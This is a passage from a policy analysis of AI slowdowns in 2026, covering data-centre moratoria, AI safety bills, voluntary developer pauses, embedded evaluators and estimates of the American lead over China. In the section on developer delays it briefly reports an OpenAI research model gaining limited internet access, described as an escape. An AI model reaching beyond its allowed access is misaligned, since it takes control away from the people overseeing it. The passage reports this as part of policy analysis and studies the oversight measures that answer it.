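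Construction is a better measure of what developers will finish. The data company Cleanview uses satellite images to record when developers lay foundations and put up steel. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports that 65 GW of American data centres were operating and another 58 GW were under construction.

Developers started building 8.4 GW of data centre capacity in the third quarter, down 28% from the record 11.7 GW in the second but 55% more than a year earlier. They started another 4.6 GW in October alone, the second-highest monthly figure on record. Three large buildings made up more than a third of this, so October's figure is weak evidence of a trend. Even so, opposition has not yet caused a lasting fall in construction.

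A fall is still possible. Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and Cleanview estimates that these states hold 41% of the country's planned data-centre capacity. Most of these pauses affect projects that have not started construction, so any effect would appear first in construction starts and later in computing power.

### Converting lost compute into months

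Astral Codex Ten's Scott Alexander estimates that having ten times as much compute is worth one to two years of lead. This makes it possible to convert a cut in compute into lost time. The rule depends on ratios, so each tenfold difference is worth the same number of months. If a country permanently loses a share *c* of the compute it would otherwise have had, and its rival's compute is unchanged, then:

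months lost = log₁₀(1 / (1 − *c*)) × 12 to 24

For a 20% cut, 1/0.8 is 1.25, and the logarithm of 1.25 is about 0.097. Multiplying by 12 and by 24 gives 1.2 to 2.3 months. Larger cuts cost disproportionately more:

| Lasting cut in American compute | Months lost |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| 30% | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| 50% | 3.6 to 7.2 |
| 90% | 12 to 24 |

Cleanview's figures allow a rough estimate of how large the cut might be. If, without pauses, developers kept starting 38 GW a year for the next two years, as they did over the past year, they would add 76 GW and bring the capacity operating or under construction to about 199 GW. If pauses in the nine states permanently eliminated 41% of the new projects, the country would lose about 31 GW, or 16% of that total. Under the rule, this equals a loss of 0.9 to 1.8 months.

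The loss of compute could be greater than the loss of power capacity. New chips do more work with the same electricity, so the unbuilt data centres would have held more than 16% of the compute. If the country lost the full 41% of its compute, it would be set back 2.7 to 5.5 months. But both calculations assume that no developer moves to another state and that the pauses never end. New York's pause is due to last no more than a year, and a project that opens a year late causes only a temporary shortfall. A long national freeze would do far more damage, because the shortfall would grow with every year of missed construction.

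The rule also assumes that developers' compute grows tenfold in about 12 to 24 months, since it treats a tenfold advantage as equivalent to that much progress. If compute grew only 2.5 times a year, tenfold growth would take about 30 months, and a 20% cut would set developers back 2.9 months instead of 1.2 to 2.3.

Developers use their compute both to build better models and to answer customers' questions. A developer short of compute could limit its free services to protect its largest training run, in which case a 20% cut in compute would cause a shorter delay than the formula suggests. The delay would be longer than the formula suggests if the blocked site was the only one large enough for that run.

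Automated research could increase the lost time further. The rule is based on the assumption that both countries soon share better training methods. But if AI systems do most of the research into those methods, a developer with less compute can run fewer of these systems and will improve its methods more slowly, so the lost time could compound.

### China has power but lacks chips

The United States has a large lead over China in compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China, according to the article on Freedom Bunker. At that ratio of about seven to one, a lasting 20% cut would still leave the United States with almost six times as much compute as China. Alexander's essay, from late 2025, put the ratio at ten to one and cited a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026, or 10 times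 as much if China kept smuggling chips at its usual rate.

China is much better than the United States at supplying power. In 2025 it added a record 430 GW of wind and solar capacity and 78 GW of coal power, as the article on Freedom Bunker reports. It can finish a 100 MW data centre in less than 12 months, half the time it takes in the United States. American power stations and storage projects typically wait about five years between applying to join the grid and starting to operate. According to the article, China's data-centre capacity was 32 GW in late 2025 and is expected to reach 40 GW a year later and more than 60 GW by 2030.

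If Cleanview's count is comparable with those figures, the United States has more data-centre capacity under construction than China will have in operation at the end of 2026.

China lacks advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, and many of its subsidised data centres run well below capacity. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, traces this underuse to a state plan launched in 2022 to move computing to western provinces, where land and energy are cheap. Many valuable uses of AI need a fast response, which is difficult to provide from a distant data centre, but local governments kept subsidising new projects anyway. More data centres of this kind would not bring China much closer to the American frontier.

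This could change once China makes enough good chips of its own, which Alexander expects in the 2030s. China's fast construction and plentiful power would then become a much greater advantage, and American restrictions still in place by then would be more dangerous than the same restrictions today.

### A second bottleneck or useful discipline?

Critics of the moratoria think the United States is giving up its advantage. The article on Freedom Bunker argues that China's main constraint is chips, which money alone cannot fix, while America's is electricity and politics. It argues that a moratorium tightens the American constraint and "adds a second one that Washington imposes on itself". The Atlantic Council article warns that the United States could lose the race by failing to build the infrastructure, even if its engineers stay ahead.

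The article on Freedom Bunker also argues that the rate at which a country adds compute matters more than the amount it already has. This is reasonable, because new chips soon outperform old ones. But by the article's figures, the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, the same months in which opponents blocked or delayed the $198 billion of projects. The opposition had therefore not yet ended the United States' advantage in new compute. The warning could still prove right, since those chips went into data centres that developers had planned earlier.

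Some critics exaggerate the effect of a single state's decision. After New York's announcement, Senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*). Yet all the data centres waiting for a grid connection in New York have about a tenth as much capacity as those operating or under construction nationally, and developers would probably not build all of them. The critics' argument is much stronger against a national freeze, or against pauses in so many states that developers run out of good sites elsewhere.

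Zhang argues that slower construction need not weaken the United States. Opposition forces developers to say who will use a data centre, whether demand will last and what will happen if the data centre does not make enough money. China's empty facilities illustrate what can happen when developers do not have to answer these questions. Zhang adds that local fights give citizens some leverage over AI companies, and that slower adoption leaves more time to deal with job losses. But Zhang accepts that too much opposition could leave the country without the computing capacity it needs to compete.

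The comparison with China only partly supports this. Local governments there subsidised projects without fully checking whether anyone needed them. American companies mostly risk their own and their investors' money, so they already have a strong reason to check, although American tax breaks weaken that incentive. Residents are also poor judges of demand for compute. They object to noise, water use and electricity bills, so they may block a data centre with a committed customer and accept a speculative one.

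Texas discourages speculation more directly. A state law passed in 2025 requires large power users to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests. These rules make it expensive to hold a place in the queue for a project that may never be built, but a developer with real customers can still pay and go ahead.

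## Safety laws and voluntary slowdowns by developers

Blocking a data centre slows AI development whether or not it makes any model safer, whereas laws about AI models and some developers' voluntary delays are meant to improve safety. Most of these safety measures slow developers only a little. The state safety laws already passed probably set American developers back by less than a week. Only bills that Congress has not passed and steps that companies took voluntarily could cause delays of weeks or months.

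### Five kinds of restriction

The main laws and bills fall into a rough order, from those that slow developers least to those that would slow them most.

| Kind of measure | Example | What could hold a developer up | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) | Publishing safety plans, reporting incidents | State laws |
| Testing and audits | FRONTIER Act | Outside audits; a government order in an emergency | House bill, revised, not passed |
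| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Waiting for permission to release each advanced model | Senate bill, not passed |
| Limits on capability growth | SAFE AI Act | Government limits on growth; tests before internal use | Discussion draft |
| Ban | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent prohibition | Bill, not passed |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make large developers publish safety plans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which analysed both as bills, explains that the plans must cover how a company assesses and reduces risks and what security measures it takes. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* contrasts laws like SB 53 with those that require a licence or a kill switch. A developer can therefore comply without slowing down, and perhaps without changing how it makes decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, complains that Anthropic wrote one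 safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy "for real".

Legislators drafted these laws in 2025, so the alarm of 2026 cannot explain them. Carnegie attributes their emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that relied more on legal liability.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, would add outside checks on AI developers. It covered companies that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those that spent more on AI, according to Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that these companies would have to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. The government could also suspend development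 that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers can keep working during an audit, so the bill would delay them little unless the government used its emergency power.

Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte's name on it. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It still sets no binding federal safety standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

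Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June an executive order asked developers to give the government voluntary access to new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but the White House shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). When export controls made Anthropic suspend two models later that month, customers lost access from 12 June to 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

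The length of an approval delay would depend largely on staffing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examined a framework with a similar requirement. It concluded that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Under a strict licensing law, a shortage of testers would leave developers waiting for approval. But they could still use their new models internally to build the next ones, so approval before release delays customers more than it delays research.

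The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by having government evaluators inside the companies test models before internal use as well. It would also let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they put into development. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research this way. The draft sets no limit itself, so officials could choose anything from no slowdown to a near halt. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

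Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. The summary quoted by WLRN defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Existing models exceed most people at mathematics and programming, so the act could outlaw products now on sale if courts and regulators read those words broadly. If they read them narrowly, it might not affect developers for years.

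None of these federal proposals is close to becoming law. From January, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster. Trump, who could veto a bill, argued in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Even so, political pressure has changed what legislators propose. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Just over four months later, the revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE would all leave stronger state laws in place. The clearest effect of a particular protest is a smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors but would not slow developers down. Whitesides's office describes the bill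 as a direct response to the July petition by AI companies' staff.

### Checking the 1% estimate

Astral Codex Ten's Scott Alexander estimated in late 2025 that safety rules would add only 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. The estimate has four steps:

1. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, have budgets of perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so Alexander allows $25 million for a developer to do similar work.
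2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. At the lower figure, $25 million is 0.1% of the total.
3. Alexander asked people who work at AI companies whether this seemed right. They said that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested about 1% overall.
4. The next round of rules would probably include outside audits and location checks for chips. Alexander guesses that these might add another 1%.

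If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys about 98% as much of it. A country able to train a model ten times as large as its rival's could then train one 9.8 times as large. Under Alexander's rule that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years, its lead would shrink by three to six days. The loss would be the same if the country started with a seven-to-one compute advantage, because it depends only on the percentage reduction in compute.

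The estimate depends most on the training cost, which was a forecast. If a training run cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the $25 million of testing would be 1% of the total, and multiplying by ten for staff and delay would give 10%. The tenfold multiplier is also weakly supported, since it comes from a few unnamed employees' impressions. But the conclusion can hold despite a large error, because a 10% increase in costs would still set developers back by only about two weeks to a month under the rule.

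The estimate includes staff time and delay, but only through those impressions. It does not mention legal risk, such as a lawsuit or an order to withdraw a model. Such costs are hard to average because they might be zero for years and then very large, as happened to Anthropic in June. The SAFE AI Act would add to them by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

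The calculation's main weakness is that it treats delay as a financial expense. A rich company can pay 1% more for training and finish on the same day, but it cannot recover 60 days spent waiting for a regulator. A rule that stopped all frontier work for two weeks would set the country back two weeks, more than twice Alexander's total, however large its advantage in compute.

Alexander was pricing disclosure, testing, audits and chip tracking, which covers most of the FRONTIER Act. Several proposals from 2026 fall outside the estimate:

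- MONITOR's requirement for approval before release
- SAFE's limits on capability growth
- the superintelligence ban
- the data-centre moratoria.

The estimate also leaves out rules on how other businesses use AI. Alexander thinks these rules could do more harm in the competition with China, which hopes to make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy. His example was a 2024 Colorado law that made schools, hospitals and other institutions check every year whether their AI systems discriminated. Colorado repealed and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, according to AI Central.

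Some safety rules might even help the United States keep its lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Better protection would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal American models, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Alexander adds that modest rules now could prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. Fist, Khan and colleagues raise a similar worry in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, and give broad bans on data centres as an example of what a political backlash could produce.

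### Amodei's essays and Altman's reply

In the September essay, Amodei wanted outsiders to confirm that companies were taking enough time over safety. He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like that of employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult and would need government support. Third, there would be coordination with authoritarian governments.

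Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who check safety but do not limit the speed of development. A slowdown would depend on agreements that did not yet exist.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Three cover safety checks: risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit the speed of development. One would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The other would make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

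A wait of 60 to 90 days would set a developer back by less than 60 to 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If the new model would have made research 25% faster, the work done during the wait would have taken 48 to 72 days with it, so the developer would lose 12 to 18 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the loss would be 30 to 45 days. The rule would therefore slow developers most when AI was speeding up its own development most, which is when Amodei most wants people to have time to study each model.

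Amodei still rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Casar answered that "laws are better" than blog posts and again called for a ban. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he is confident that AI can be safe, or says whether he would favour a pause that included every country.

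Altman's reply in September also ruled out stopping. He accepted that evaluations and monitoring would be costly, but thought pacing "well worth this cost", according to Business Today. He wanted federal rules, but said companies should not wait for them. OpenAI had begun to write safety cases (documented arguments that an activity is safe) before some reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model trains on practice tasks. A safety case slows development only if the company finds its own argument unconvincing and postpones the run.

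Both men were responding to events inside the industry at least as much as to voters. Amodei's stated reasons, faster AI research and the Hugging Face attack, both came from within the industry, and his first essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, had recently left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Pressure from employees may well have affected the timing, though there is less evidence that opinion polls did.

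### Delays that developers chose

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

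Unlike a promise to carry out more tests, these pauses limited speed. They total about 25 days, but OpenAI probably lost less time than that because the August pause covered only part of the training. Public pressure is a weak explanation for the September pause, since the company had an immediate safety problem to fix. But another escape would have been much more embarrassing after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had an extra reason to stop.

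On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker, the company wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It must now wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help with research on future models, except for safety work.

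Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. But the American lead would shrink by that much only if Anthropic would otherwise have built the best American model and no American rival took its place. Google, one such rival, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that slows down alone can therefore fall behind its domestic competitors without reducing the American lead by much.

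This delay was partly political. Amodei presented Anthropic's steps as a way to show that the company believes in the rules it wants Congress to pass. He was trying to influence legislation, and Congress was already under public pressure to act.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Evaluators inside a company could find out whether it is keeping its promises, including any promise to slow down. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its employees. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Mowshowitz argues that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

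The evaluators cannot order a company to stop, and they may struggle to stay independent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf instead compares Amodei's plan to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it audited. Evaluators who earn a fraction of an AI engineer's salary may also hope for a job at the company they are assessing. A law could partly solve this problem by guaranteeing access and preventing companies from dismissing evaluators they dislike. Schiff (2026) calls for such a law for every developer in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

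The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends some of these checks to more companies. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
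- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Schiff objected that there is "too much profit motive" for self-policing to work, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The White House has since become somewhat firmer. The Super Intelligence Force it created in October has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

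Public pressure probably helped produce the accord. Trump signed it 15 days after saying the idea of AI destroying the world was a hoax, and five weeks before an election in which AI had become an issue. Because the accord did not limit the speed of AI development, he could respond to voters' worries and still maintain that America must stay ahead.

### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Critics accuse the developers of regulatory capture, which means shaping their industry's rules for their own benefit. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues that everything he proposes would also help Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of its rivals. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

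Anthropic would benefit if its competitors had to bear the same costs, but a common rule is also the usual remedy when competition puts the more careful company at a disadvantage. A testing requirement can still be useful even if it benefits Anthropic, though that benefit is a reason to examine the details of the company's proposals.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that rules written for companies with "armies of lawyers" could keep newcomers out, and that Amodei does not explain who would control the officials with the power to shut models down. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act partly address the first objection by putting their heaviest duties on the largest developers. A small start-up would avoid most of the cost, but a growing company would face new expenses when it reached the threshold. Raising the thresholds would not address the second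 objection. Officials with wide discretion over AI companies could use it to punish their political opponents.

The best evidence for the charge of self-interest is a bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Mowshowitz concluded in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than weak rules for everyone.

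Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, particularly on emergency shutdowns and the government's power to write detailed rules. He thought those weaknesses might be justified, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse such powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon had banned the company in February and the government had forced it to suspend two models in June.

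Amodei's November essay proposes tougher terms than the October draft. States could go further than federal law in most areas, and a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Anthropic would give up some legal protection under those terms.

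## The size of the American lead and how a delay would reduce it

The best Chinese models are probably six or seven months behind the best publicly released American models, and perhaps eight or nine months behind the best that American developers have built. If the United States developed AI at half speed for a year while China kept its usual pace, the lead would shrink by six months. If half of China's progress came from following American developers, the lead would shrink by only three months. Researchers have only rough estimates of that share.

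### How researchers measure the lead

To express a lead in months, researchers rate many models on one scale of ability and then compare the dates when American and Chinese models reached the same level. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. A statistical method borrowed from school examinations estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a good result on a hard test counts for more. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model released so far and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better.

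From 2023 to the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, used a similar method on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own results suggested only two. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one public mathematics competition, but V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so unpublished ones are better evidence of general ability. CAISI is not a neutral party, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

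Several estimates of the American lead from 2026 are a little shorter. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models level with American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that from January to May, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The gap rises to six months if an open model counts as caught up only when its estimated score is higher, rather than when it has a plausible chance of being as good.

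The estimates of the American lead from autumn vary more. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, from October, puts it at three to six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, gives six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months.

| Source | Models or period | Chinese models behind by |
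|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| NDTV (UK AI Security Institute) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hindustan Times | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the lead can look like 3%

Another well-known figure makes the American lead look almost negligible, but it is a percentage that means very little. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports Stanford University's 2026 AI Index finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7% in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. As in chess, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other, but the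 zero point is arbitrary, so the same difference could be a much larger or smaller percentage of the rating.

The difference in March was 39 points, which implies that people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. In May 2023 it was more than 300 points, which implies about 85%. To ordinary users, Chinese models have clearly caught up a great deal. But many users ask questions that both models answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on the hardest work, such as AI research.

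Bloomberg Intelligence also found a gap of 3%, down from 15% earlier in 2026, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Bloomberg used LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model released in September scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Scores on a test like this bunch together as they approach 100, so it also helps to compare the marks each model lost. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more than Anthropic's. Converting either percentage into months would require knowing how quickly scores were rising.

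The lead also depends on the task. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, beat its American rivals at building the visible parts of websites, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as reset overnight. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index dominated by agent tasks and short coding problems. On a preliminary ECI score, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on very hard mathematics.

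The government assessment *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models in hacking, one of the abilities that worry safety researchers most. China may therefore be level with the United States in some commercial uses of AI but still well behind in the abilities that matter most for security.

### The time China needs to catch up

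All these estimates measure how long ago American developers reached the level that Chinese developers are at now. Someone planning a slowdown also needs to know how long Chinese developers would take to reach today's American frontier. The two periods are equal only if Chinese developers make that progress as fast as American developers did.

Kimi K3 shows how far they can differ. In April, Anthropic had given selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Kimi K3. From the trends up to July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, about 8.6 months after that model's release, and that the Chinese trend as a whole would do so in March 2027, after 11 months. Counted from Kimi K3's release, the wait was between five and eight months. These forecasts are uncertain because they extend trend lines through a few models and because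 scaling01 had to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

The American lead is longer than release dates suggest, because companies have models they haven't yet released. Epoch AI dates models by their release, but Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its partners could. Chinese developers tend to release their models sooner after finishing them. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though the figure is a personal estimate. Two months may become too little while Anthropic's halt on new releases lasts, because public tests could show China catching up even if the American lead in unreleased models stays the same.

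A month of lead also means a larger gap in ability when AI improves faster. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now". By scaling01's trend lines, OpenAI's models were gaining about 14 ECI points a year and Anthropic's about 25. Seven months of progress is about eight points at OpenAI's rate and 15 at Anthropic's. The United States could therefore lose months of its lead and still be further ahead in ability than before.

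### The arithmetic of a delay

Amodei wrote in September that pacing among democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If democracies slow down by more than that lead, he expects Chinese projects that have not slowed to pull ahead. Sacks, who put the lead at six to nine months, drew a stricter conclusion, that "every month counts".

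Both arguments depend on what China would do while America slowed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the size of the gap during a slowdown matters more than its size today. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

lead afterwards = *L* − (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)*T*

Here *L* is the initial lead in months, and *T* is the length of the slowdown. American developers work at a fraction *f* of their normal speed, and a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on following them.

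The formula counts progress in months at the normal pace. During the slowdown, American developers make *fT* months of progress. Chinese developers make (1 − *d*)*T* months through their own work. The rest of their progress slows with the Americans', to *dfT* months. Subtracting the American total from the Chinese total gives the loss in the American lead, (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)*T*.

Suppose the lead is seven months and American developers work at half speed for a year. If *d* is 0, China makes 12 months of progress and the United States makes six, so the lead falls to one month. If *d* is 0.5, China makes nine months of progress and the lead falls to four months. The table shows the remaining lead after other slowdowns, with a minus sign where China would be ahead.

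| American speed for 12 months | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.25 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Half | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Full stop | −5.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Amodei's limit is exact only if *d* is 0, in which case American developers could give up seven months of progress before China caught up. If *d* is 0.5, they could give up 14 months. The same correction applies to unintended delays. A large loss of data centres might delay American developers by one or two months, but with *d* at 0.5 the lead would shrink by only half that.

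The outcome also depends on the starting lead. If that lead is only four months, a year at half speed puts China two months ahead when *d* is 0 and leaves the United States one month ahead when *d* is 0.5.

These results are illustrative, because the formula leaves out several things that could change them greatly. The most important is the acceleration Amodei described, in which AI speeds up AI research. The formula assumes that China's work continues at a constant speed. If Chinese developers' models instead made their research 50% faster during a year in which America worked at half speed, China would make 18 months of progress and the United States six. With *d* at 0, a seven-month American lead would become a five-month Chinese one.

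The effect could also favour the United States, which has far more compute for automated research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that this advantage in compute leads to an advantage in methods. In that case the American lead would grow if nobody slowed down. A slowdown would then deprive the lead of this growth as well as the months in the formula, unless American developers kept using AI for research at the same rate.

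The formula also treats *d* as constant, but China's dependence would change during a slowdown. At first, Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already public, so they would slow down less than *d* implies. Later they would run out of new things to copy. The Chinese government might also respond by spending more on AI, or by slowing down too.

### How much China depends on American developers

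China is a fast follower in AI, meaning it stays close behind the leader by copying and adapting what the leader has shown to work. *America First*, an essay by mtslive, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models alone might slow both countries without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, because nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

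The most useful estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and starts from compute. As ChinaTalk explains, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. On past trends, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Alexander's rule for converting compute into time would give 14 to 29 months. The institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments to estimate that distillation cuts the 13-month lead by about 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times.

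A value of about one half for *d* is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. These figures measure how far following has already brought China, whereas *d* concerns how fast China would advance if America slowed. Suppose China would be 13.5 months behind on its own and copying reduces this to seven. With America at half speed, China's independent work would gain half a month every month and catch up after 27 months, the same result as a constant *d* of about 0.48. But if Chinese developers kept the 6.5 months they had already gained and continued from there at full speed, *d* would be 0 and they would catch up after 14 months.

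#### Distillation

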